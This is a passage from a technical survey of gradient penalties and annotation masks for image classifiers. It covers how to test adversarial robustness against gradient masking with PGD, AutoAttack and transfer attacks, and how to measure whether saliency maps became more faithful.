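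In all three cases, the corresponding penalty on plain input gradients did worse. On the gene data, it did not significantly improve on an ordinary network. These results support the view that local gradients are a poor measure of importance, although none of these tests used annotation masks.

Heo and colleagues' reply to their own objection is to train on altered inputs. They keep the ordinary loss and add the loss after the worst change to the marked pixels:

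$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa} L(\theta,\, x + A \odot \delta,\, y)$$

In this formula, α is a fixed weight, κ is the largest change allowed per pixel, and the product $A \odot \delta$ sets the change to zero wherever the mask $A$ is zero. This is adversarial training in which the attacker can change only the irrelevant part of the image. PGD can search for the worst change. For small networks, interval bound propagation can instead compute bounds on the logits that hold for every allowed change.

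Training on altered inputs has the opposite weakness of struggling when many pixels are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has one relevant input, equal to the target plus noise of variance $1/K$, and $D$ irrelevant inputs that each equal the target exactly. Training with random changes to the irrelevant inputs gives the relevant input a weight of $K/(K+D)$. For $K = 10$, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant input but 0.02 with 400, because the random changes average out across many inputs.

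Their version of Decoy MNIST is difficult for this reason. The decoy fills half of the image, and either half may contain it. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test images, where the groups are the classes, or for skin lesions the combinations of class and patch:

| Training | Decoy MNIST (%) | Plant leaves (%) | Skin lesions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Annotation penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
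| PGD on marked pixels | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

On Decoy MNIST, combining the annotation penalty with interval bounds succeeded where each method alone failed, apparently because only the combination made the decoy half's gradient small both in absolute terms and relative to the digit half's. The penalty alone made the decoy's gradient tiny but also shrank the digit's, so the decoy's was still about a quarter the size of the digit's. With interval bounds alone, this ratio was only 0.05, but the decoy's gradient was about 3,000 times larger than with the penalty alone.

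The annotation penalty can also reduce accuracy more than PGD does. On six ImageNet classes with masks for irrelevant regions, the penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while PGD on the marked pixels lowered it to 93.8% and combining the two lowered it to 94.6%. The combination also made the network least sensitive to noise in the irrelevant regions relative to the relevant ones. The evidence therefore better supports training with both when the extra computation is acceptable.

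### Corrected maps and performance elsewhere

Even if a penalty corrects the saliency maps, the network may not do better on new data. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this on chest X-rays. In one experiment, networks were trained to detect an enlarged heart. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection of X-rays and 10% from another, and in the test data the proportions were reversed. The masks marked the edges of the image as irrelevant, because earlier networks had often identified the collection from the patient's shoulders.

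In a second experiment, on pneumonia, the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks marked as irrelevant everything outside the boxes that experts drew around signs of disease. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one (0.5 for guessing). Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how well the input-gradient map matches the relevant region.

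| Training | Collection shift: AUC | Overlap | View shift: AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Annotation penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff penalises differences between a network's internal activations for the full image and for a copy with a shuffled background. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to the inputs marked as irrelevant. In the pneumonia experiment, ActDiff generalised best, although its saliency maps overlapped slightly less with the relevant region than those of the ordinary network. GradMask's maps overlapped most with that region, but its classifier did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an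 unreliable way to diagnose whether a network will generalise.

The original annotation penalty, however, hardly changed the maps in either experiment, so the experiments don't show what happens when it does correct them. A possible reason for the small change is the factor $1-2p$ in the two-class gradient, which lets a network reduce the penalty by being uncertain. GradMask, which differentiates the logits and has no such factor, did change the maps. It also raised the AUC slightly in the experiment on enlarged hearts.

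Viviano and colleagues also acknowledge that they used small datasets and large shifts, and that a mask cannot remove a shortcut inside the region it leaves unmarked. X-rays from different hospitals may differ in contrast or sharpness across the whole image, including the heart, so a network that uses only the heart region can still exploit the difference. When they placed a shortcut in a separate part of synthetic images, though, networks with better maps did generalise better. Annotation penalties are therefore most promising for shortcuts with a definite location, such as a patch or a hospital tag, and should be judged by accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer works.

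### Masks from other models

Drawing masks takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines objects. Training a classifier to make its Grad-CAM maps match these masks lowered accuracy on all four photograph collections in the VLCS benchmark, compared with the same training without masks. The largest drop was from 80.3% to 77.7%. SAM has no information about which object the task is about, and it often outlined the surroundings instead.

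Their own method, ALIGN, trains a second network to produce the masks. This masker is trained to find a small, smooth region from which the classifier can recognise the correct class, but whose removal prevents it from doing so. Training alternates between adapting the masker to the classifier and teaching the classifier to predict the labels and match its Grad-CAM maps to the masks.

Hong and colleagues trained on each VLCS collection and tested on the other three. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in 8 of the 12 combinations. The largest gain was from 90.0% to 96.6%, when training on LabelMe and testing on Caltech101. The largest loss was from 73.4% to 65.8%, when training on SUN09 and testing on Caltech101. They did not compare ALIGN with a penalty on input gradients.

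ALIGN also cannot replace an annotator who knows about a shortcut. If the classifier recognises benign lesions by a coloured patch, the patch is the kind of small region that the masker is trained to find. Its objective does not distinguish valid evidence from evidence that merely predicts the label in the training data.

### What a partial mask protects against

An adversarial attacker may change any pixel, including those that the annotator left unmarked. To first order, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise the loss by

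$$\varepsilon\sum_{i\ \text{marked}}|g_i| \;+\; \varepsilon\sum_{i\ \text{unmarked}}|g_i|$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. A successful annotation penalty removes most of the first sum and does not target the second. The square in Decoy MNIST covers 16 of 784 pixels. If the gradient were equally large everywhere, removing it from the square would reduce the attacker's gain by only 2%. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can also move the part of the budget that would have gone to the marked pixels to the unmarked ones.

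The reduction is larger if the network depended heavily on the shortcut. In Decoy MNIST, the shades for successive digits are 25 brightness levels apart, so changing the square by 13 levels, about 5% of the pixel range, can bring it closer to another digit's shade than to its original one. This change would easily fool a network that relied on the square alone. Masks can prevent this attack, but the network must then rely more on the digit's strokes, and the gradient there may grow. A partial mask can therefore leave a network as vulnerable as before, or more so, to an attacker who alters the strokes.

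Even within the marked region, the gradient penalty protects only against small changes to the training images. Training with PGD on the marked pixels extends this to changes of up to κ per pixel, but without a guarantee, because PGD may miss the worst change. Interval bounds do give a guarantee for a particular image if they show that the correct class keeps the highest logit throughout the allowed range. Both kinds of training vary only the marked pixels, so neither defends against changes to the others.

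Defending the whole image requires a term that covers every pixel, such as a general gradient-norm penalty or adversarial training. Some explanation-guided adversarial training methods combine such a term with annotations. Anyone who reports the robustness of a network trained with masks should therefore attack all the pixels and give the result for marked pixels separately.

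## Testing whether the robustness survives strong attacks

Most attacks look for harmful changes by following the input gradient, which a gradient-norm penalty shrinks. If such an attack fails, the loss may stay low everywhere within the budget, or the gradient may be masked, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Another attack might succeed on an image where this one failed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness. Finlay and Oberman note that several earlier defences based on small gradients had only hidden the gradients, and that researchers now treat such methods with "a healthy dose of skepticism".

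### Defensive distillation, a false defence

Defensive distillation, which divides the logits by a large temperature $T$ during training, is the standard example. One network learns from the labels, and a second with the same architecture learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities. After training, the user removes the division.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested distilled networks with $T = 50$, which means the logits are divided by 50 during training. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.993 during training. The divided logits then differ by 5, so the original logits differ by 250. Without the division, the wrong class has a probability of about $10^{-109}$. This is smaller than the smallest positive number in single precision, about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores it as zero, and the loss gradient becomes zero too.

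When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a set of letter images, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that most FGSM examples computed on distilled networks were identical to the original images, so the networks classified them well. When the examples came from another network, distilled networks did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse.

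Multiplying the weights of the earlier logistic classifier by 125 has the same effect. Its margin becomes 250 and its computed gradient becomes zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged at any ε. An attacker can still change the decision by moving each coordinate of the input by 0.6 in the right direction. The signs of the original classifier's gradient give that direction, so a transfer attack succeeds.

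A targeted attack also gets past the problem. It lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label $t$. When the network is certain of the correct class $y$, the gradient of that loss is approximately

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_t) \approx \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_t$$

This difference doesn't shrink as confidence grows. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's tests, the distilled networks had very large targeted gradients and were as vulnerable to targeted attacks as undefended networks.

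Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2018 that distillation was not an isolated case. As Yu and colleagues recount, many defences turned out to rely on masked gradients, which had inflated their reported robustness, and stronger attacks defeated them. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) summarises the three kinds of misleading gradient that Athalye and colleagues identified, and the attack technique they proposed for each:

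- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative. The attacker substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence makes random choices at test time. The attacker averages the gradient over many of those choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable, for which the gradient behaves normally.

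A gradient penalty affects only training, so the finished network has no random step or added preprocessing. This rules out stochastic gradients. The remaining dangers are that an overconfident network's gradients vanish, or that the loss is flat at the image but steep nearby, a particular risk with ReLU.

### What the 2018 experiments could show

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST. They compared undefended networks, distilled networks, networks trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3, and networks trained with a gradient penalty. For each network they computed FGSM examples and targeted one-step examples, and they tested every network on every set. This gave both white-box and transfer results from the same experiment.

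The penalised networks strongly resisted adversarial examples generated against the other three kinds of network. Networks trained on FGSM examples were sometimes slightly more robust up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in their training, but the penalised networks were generally more robust at larger ε.

Adversarial examples computed on the penalised networks, by contrast, fooled all the networks, including the penalised ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledged that the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks. The penalty therefore protected against transferred examples only when the attacker computed them on an unpenalised network. An attacker without access to the weights could train another penalised network and compute the examples on that. On SVHN, combining the penalty with training on FGSM examples gave the best results against white-box attacks and ordinary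 transfer attacks, but no network withstood examples transferred from a penalised one.

Choosing λ by accuracy on transferred FGSM examples also favoured the transfer results. Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran a targeted attack with many steps, as well as JSMA, which changes only a few pixels. But the altered images often resembled the target class, so they asked people to judge the images and did not report accuracy. That was reasonable for those images, but it means the study has no robust accuracy figure for a multi-step attack at a fixed budget.

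The results give some evidence against masking. Attacks using a distilled network's own gradients failed even though transferred examples worked, whereas penalised networks were vulnerable to attacks using their own gradients and mostly resisted transferred examples. The penalised networks' targeted and untargeted gradients were also of similar size, while in distilled networks the untargeted gradients vanished and the targeted ones exploded. The penalty therefore changed the networks differently from distillation. The experiments did not show that penalised networks could withstand an attacker who knew their weights.

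### The audit of 2019

Finlay and Oberman tested their penalised networks with PGD and three other attacks on each of 1,000 images, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The other three work differently:

- The Carlini-Wagner attack includes the decision boundary in the quantity it optimises.
- LogBarrier is a non-local attack, so it doesn't depend on the gradient at the original image.
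- The Boundary attack uses only the network's decisions and needs no gradients.

PGD found the smallest change on most images, which suggests that the gradients were generally informative. But another attack found a smaller one on a significant portion of images, so using PGD alone would have overstated the robustness. Finlay and Oberman don't say by how much. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about three percentage points in either direction.

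The penalised CIFAR-10 networks kept much of their robustness under this test, as the earlier sections show. On ImageNet, robustness depended heavily on the attack budget. Finlay and Oberman measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the five most probable. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, accuracy was 47.2% for the network with the strongest penalty and 9.8% for the undefended one. At 8/255, the figures were 4.1% and 1.1%. The penalised networks used an ℓ2 penalty, which is not the one best suited in theory to ℓ∞ attacks.

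Finlay and Oberman also used randomised smoothing, which doesn't depend on an attack. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. One can use the size of the majority to calculate an ℓ2 distance within which the vote will not change. On CIFAR-10, the strongest ℓ2 penalty gave a certified accuracy of 53% at a distance of 0.25, compared with 10% for the undefended network, which is what a classifier that always gives the same answer would score. Two methods designed for smoothing reached 60% and 74%.

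Masked gradients can't inflate these figures, because the calculation uses no gradients. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the network's prediction on a single image, and it covers only ℓ2 changes. The figures are therefore good evidence that the penalty makes predictions more stable over a neighbourhood, but they don't confirm the robust accuracy that the attacks measured.

### The audit of 2024

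Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested their penalised Swin Transformer more thoroughly. The table shows its accuracy on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8 |
| 100-step PGD, following the gradient itself instead of its sign | 65 |
| 100-step PGD, transferred from an adversarially trained Swin Transformer | 63.6 |
| 100-step PGD on the penalised network | 54 |
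| AutoAttack | 51.6 |

If the penalty had masked the gradients, PGD run directly on the penalised network would have had little gradient information to follow. Examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, which has usable gradients, should then have fooled the penalised network more often than the direct attack did. Instead, the direct attack fooled it on nearly ten percentage points more of the images, so knowing the penalised network's own gradients helped the attacker considerably.

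AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a further 2.4 points. It includes the gradient-free Square Attack. If the gradients are masked, Square Attack should succeed on many images where PGD fails. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't report Square Attack separately, but if AutoAttack succeeded wherever PGD did, Square Attack added at most those 2.4 points.

A gap of this size is normal. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy under 100-step PGD with the cross-entropy loss was usually 2.0 to 3.6 points higher than under AutoAttack. The exceptions were two models listed as "Mixing", with gaps of 6.9 and 9.2 points.

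The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack was larger in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255. The network trained with the gradient penalty had 46.7% accuracy under 50-step PGD with five random restarts and 39.6% under AutoAttack. PGD also overestimated the robustness of an adversarially trained network of the same design, which dropped from 48.9% to 42.1%, so the penalty is unlikely to be the cause of the gap.

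The attacks had also nearly converged. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks from 100 to 200 raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. An extended version of AutoAttack, which added another loss and another attack aimed at the decision boundary, raised it by 0.08 points and took over five times as much computation.

Together these results make large-scale masking very unlikely, but an attack outside the suite might still succeed on some of the remaining 51.6% of images. The transfer test also used only one source network, and a second penalised network might have been more effective, as it was in 2018.

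### A test procedure

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. The checklist recommends adapting attacks to the defence, using a diverse set of them, and checking that they have converged. The tests below for a gradient penalty start with those that find problems with the least work. All the tests should use the same images, and the results should show which attack succeeded on which image.

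1. Run FGSM and then PGD with the same budget. Accuracy should be lower under PGD. If it is higher, either the gradients are misleading or the step size is wrong. If it is far lower, the FGSM result is worthless. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw this in a Swin Transformer trained on FGSM examples, which at one point had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.8% under 100-step PGD.

2. Double the number of PGD steps until accuracy stops falling, and repeat from several random starting points. Accuracy that keeps falling means that the attack has not yet converged, so the current figure is too high. The last few steps usually matter little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that cutting AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40, and leaving out FAB, raised measured accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

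3. Increase the budget until accuracy reaches chance level or below. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can truly stay above chance on classes of equal size. A plateau above that level means that the attack is failing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives randomness in the model as one possible cause. The accuracy of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalised network fell smoothly towards zero as they raised the budget to 32/255.

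4. Run a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack on the images that survived PGD. It has less information than PGD and normally adds few successes. If it succeeds on many of these images, the gradients are hiding harmful changes. Its failure proves little, because it may simply need more queries than the standard 5,000.

5. Transfer examples from an ordinarily trained network, an adversarially trained one and a second penalised one with a different random start. The warning sign is a transferred attack that does more damage than the direct one. Even if it does less damage overall, images on which only the transferred attack succeeds deserve a closer look.

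6. Replace the cross-entropy loss with others. One option is the gap between the largest wrong logit and the correct one, and another is the loss for a chosen wrong class. A drop of two or three points is common. A much larger one means that the network resists a particular loss. For the ImageNet model listed as "Mixing", Xie and colleagues measured 67.6% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 59.8% with the logit gap.

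The last step is especially important for a gradient penalty, since training shrinks the gradient of the same cross-entropy loss that ordinary PGD follows. The replacement loss also has to keep its gradient when the network is confident. Xie and colleagues recommend the probability margin, $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability among the wrong classes. On ImageNet, it lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.2 points more than the strongest of the other losses they tried on each model. But its gradient is

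$$p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x \log p_{\max}$$

When $p_y$ is almost one, the gradient in the first term and the factor $p_{\max}$ in the second are both nearly zero. The attack would therefore fail on an overconfident network for the same reason cross-entropy PGD does. The logit gap doesn't have this weakness, so it is the better first check for masking.

A smooth PGD loss curve is weak evidence of robustness, and so is agreement between successive gradients. A curve that rises smoothly and levels off shows only that the attack has settled. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) found similar loss curves and gradient agreement in adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of attack steps before the first mistake distinguished the networks better. The study was small and tested one simple architecture, but it is a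 reason to count failures instead of inspecting curves.

A fair comparison puts both the penalised network and the adversarially trained one through every step. The other shortcut is to test only the penalised network and assume that the adversarially trained one doesn't mask gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can also mask them with some batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights.

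AutoAttack covers much of this procedure in one run, and its result can be compared with published figures. It should supplement the separate tests, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether gradient-based or gradient-free attacks caused the errors.

### Newer attacks and recent re-tests

Some attacks are now stronger than AutoAttack, but they lower the accuracy of leading models only slightly further. Xie and colleagues' probability margin attack (PMA) gave accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of AutoAttack's on all 29 models they tested, in about 3% of the running time. Combining PMA with many other attacks lowered accuracy on the top ten CIFAR-10 models by up to one percentage point more than AutoAttack did. For routine use, they recommend PMA together with a version of PGD that targets several wrong classes in turn.

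Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise AutoAttack for testing only one budget at a time. Their attacks search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image, so one run gives accuracy at every budget. The choice of budget can affect which defence ranks highest. When they varied the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking.

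One of those ten was a model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. On 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 53.9% under AutoAttack and 54.1% under the new attacks, so the new attacks were no stronger there. With an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, its accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack but only 15.5% under the new attacks, the largest difference among the 30 models in the study. AutoAttack may therefore overestimate this model's robustness when the attack uses a norm the model wasn't trained to resist.

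It is unclear how far this result applies to the plain gradient penalty. Scionis and colleagues don't say which version of the model they tested, and they list it as adversarially trained. With 1,000 images, a result of 53.9% is consistent with either the network penalised on clean images (51.6%) or the one penalised on attacked images (56.5%). Their attacks also all use gradients, and they acknowledge that such attacks can't fairly assess a defence that masks its gradients. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is therefore still needed alongside the newer suite.

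Some recent work on related penalties still relies on weaker evidence. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) reports that a derivative penalty raised accuracy by 1.04 percentage points under ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. Since PGD with the cross-entropy loss commonly overstates accuracy by two or three points, a stronger attack could erase or enlarge a gain of that size.

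## Testing whether the explanations have improved

A network can withstand every attack in the last section and still have poor saliency maps, so the explanations need separate tests. "More interpretable" can mean that the maps look sensible to people, or that they are sparse, stable or faithful. Penalised networks have clearly better-looking maps, but the evidence that these maps are also more faithful is much weaker. Faithfulness is what matters to someone who uses a map to judge a prediction.

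### A measure for each property

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measure whether saliency maps look sensible by comparing them with the edges in the image. The saliency at each pixel is the largest absolute gradient of the class score over the three colour channels. Sobel filters estimate how fast the image changes horizontally and vertically at that pixel, and the edge strength is the sum of the squares of these two estimates. Each map's score is the correlation, over all pixels, between the logarithms of saliency and edge strength. The edge map itself would score 1 without using the network, so a high score shows only that a saliency map resembles the image's edges.

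The Gini index measures sparsity. Bhusal and colleagues sort the absolute values of a map with $d$ pixels from smallest to largest, $|\phi|_{(1)}$ to $|\phi|_{(d)}$, and compute

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|\phi|_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

For a map of four pixels, the index is 0 if all are equally bright, 0.5 if two share all the brightness equally, and 0.75 if one has it all. In a large image, the index for a single bright pixel approaches 1. Multiplying the map by a constant doesn't change the index, so a penalty cannot improve it just by making the gradient smaller.

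Bhusal and colleagues measure stability in two ways. For input-side stability, they add Gaussian noise that leaves the predicted class unchanged, and compare the maps before and after with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. For output-side stability, they use relative output stability (ROS):

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \varepsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

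The maximum is over nearby images $x'$ with the same predicted class, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is the pixel-by-pixel relative change in the map, and the denominator is the change in the logits. Despite its name, a lower ROS means a more stable map.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing pixels. ROAD removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and fills each gap with a noisy average of its surroundings so that the image still looks fairly natural. If the map is faithful, the network should soon fail. The score averages the drop in the output over the steps, and higher is better. If the output falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in three steps, the drops are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Bhusal and colleagues divide the sum of the drops by the number of steps plus one, which gives 0.35.

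### The human study of 2018

Ross and Doshi-Velez ran their pilot study on digits altered by JSMA for MNIST and by a targeted, multi-step gradient attack for SVHN. Each of the 11 subjects saw 30 images, made by attacking an ordinary network, a distilled one and a penalised one. Every image had fooled its network into predicting the target digit. Without seeing the original label, subjects entered the most plausible and second most plausible digit, or marked the image as unrecognisable. A network's mistake counted as reasonable if the subject gave the target digit as either answer or marked the image as unrecognisable.

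| Judgement | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: taken for target (%) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable (%) | 26.0 | 23.5 | 41.8 |
| SVHN: taken for target (%) | 40.0 | 1.7 | 46.3 |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable (%) | 63.3 | 25.4 | 81.5 |

The study was very small. Eleven people each judged 30 images, giving 330 judgements in total, or about 55 for each network on each dataset. The 16.4% therefore represents about nine judgements and the 2.0% about one. The differences between the ordinary and penalised networks in the share of unreasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study didn't include an adversarially trained network, so it cannot show whether the penalty does anything that other ways of making a network robust do not.

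The experiment also did not test explanations. Subjects judged whether an altered 3 looked like an 8, which measures how plausible the attacks are. They never saw a saliency map or had to work out why a network had made its prediction. Plausible attacks and good explanations are related, because these attacks follow the gradient, and a gradient shaped like a digit will tend to produce digit-like changes. But JSMA keeps altering pixels until the network changes its prediction or the attack reaches a distortion limit. A more robust network may therefore require larger changes, which are more likely to turn one digit into another.

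Ross and Doshi-Velez had only pictures as evidence that the gradients themselves had improved. The penalised networks' gradients looked smoother and made more intuitive sense, while adversarial training improved gradients only slightly. They said they could make no quantitative claim about this. A direct test would show people the gradient maps and ask them to predict the network's answers on new images, or to identify which of two networks relies on a shortcut.

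### Maps that follow edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues supplied a number in 2024. They averaged the edge correlation over 10,000 ImageNet validation images for three Swin Transformers:

| Training | Class-score gradient | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial training | +0.56 | +0.57 |

The ordinary network's gradients were largest in flat areas, while the two robust networks' gradients were largest along edges. The standard deviation across images was about 0.15, so the difference is large. The result also contradicts the impression from 2018 that adversarial training improves the look of the gradients much less than the penalty does. The 2018 networks trained on one-step attacks, whereas the adversarially trained network here used three-step PGD, which may explain the discrepancy.

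Edges are a crude standard for a good explanation, because the Sobel filters respond to every outline in the picture, including those of objects unrelated to the label. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think the correlation therefore understates how well the gradients follow the relevant object, but they did not test this. A network that recognised a cow by the outline of the fence behind it could also score well.

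### Sparser maps that are less stable by one measure

Bhusal and colleagues tested the other three properties in 2026, but for adversarial training, not gradient penalties. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on PGD attacks, and with adversarially trained networks that also smoothed their internal features. The smoothing block blurs each channel with a Gaussian filter after the first convolutional or residual block, recombines the channels with learned weights, and adds the result back to the original features. The table shows results for plain gradient maps, on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly:

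| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Gini index | ROS (lower is better) | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
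| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

On all three datasets, adversarial training made the maps sparser and, by the SSIM measure, more stable under noise, but it made ROS worse. Smoothing recovered about two thirds of that loss on Fashion-MNIST and more on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. The results also depended on the filter. On ImageNette, mean and median filters lowered ROS to 2.52 and 2.55, better than ordinary training. The ImageNette results deserve less weight, because the adversarially trained network kept only 12.2% accuracy under PGD and so was hardly robust.

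ROS may also exaggerate the problem. Halving all of a network's logits doesn't change its decisions, or its maps once their brightness is normalised, but it halves the denominator of ROS and so doubles the score. Adversarial training also shrinks the denominator, because it makes a network react less to small changes in the input. Sparse maps increase the numerator, because dividing by pixels close to zero turns tiny changes into large relative ones. So the higher ROS doesn't show that the maps change more in any way a viewer would notice.

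Faithfulness hardly changed, except for the smoothed network on ImageNette. Changing the explanation method affected it much more. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a blank image to the real one, then multiply the result by the difference between the two images. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients scored 0.42 on ROAD for the ordinary network, while the plain gradient scored 0.23 for the adversarially trained network.

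People nevertheless preferred the new maps. In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the most comprehensible, 27% the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary network's. Ratings rose by about a point on two datasets where ROAD had changed by no more than 0.04. The students had no way to check whether a map was right, and one praised the smoothed maps because they better matched the object. A method that raises trust without raising faithfulness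 could make a wrong explanation more persuasive.

Some of this probably carries over to gradient penalties. For a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, Bhusal and colleagues prove that

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_s |H''(s)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

A gradient penalty tends to shrink $w$, which tightens this limit on how much the map can change. In deep networks with smooth activations, the penalty reduced curvature almost as much as adversarial training did, so the map will probably be more stable under noise. ROS could well get worse, because the penalty also makes the outputs less sensitive. Sparsity will probably improve less. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found more near-zero gradient values in their adversarially trained network than in the penalised one, but nearly all of the difference was in the green channel, and they could not explain why.

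### Attacking the map

Random noise is a mild test of stability. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, from May 2026, searches for the small change to the image that alters the map most while keeping the output nearly constant. It scales both maps to length 1 and measures the distance between them, which is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where α is the angle between the maps. This distance depends only on the maps' patterns, so a smaller gradient or logit does not improve the score by itself.

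This study did include a gradient penalty, although under another name. Its "explicit curvature regularization" adds the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient of the true label's log probability, which is exactly Drucker and Le Cun's penalty with the cross-entropy loss. The networks trained from scratch on ImageNette:

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy (%) | Map sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy (%) | Map sensitivity |
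|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 |
| Gradient penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 |
| One-step adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | 68 | 0.08 |
| High learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 |

For ResNet-50, the attack turned the map by about 36 degrees after ordinary training and by about 6 degrees with the penalty. This is the most direct evidence that a gradient penalty stabilises explanations. The penalised networks also had the highest accuracy. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the maps were already fairly stable and the penalty added little. The adversarial training used a single attack step, so the results do not show how the penalty compares with PGD training.

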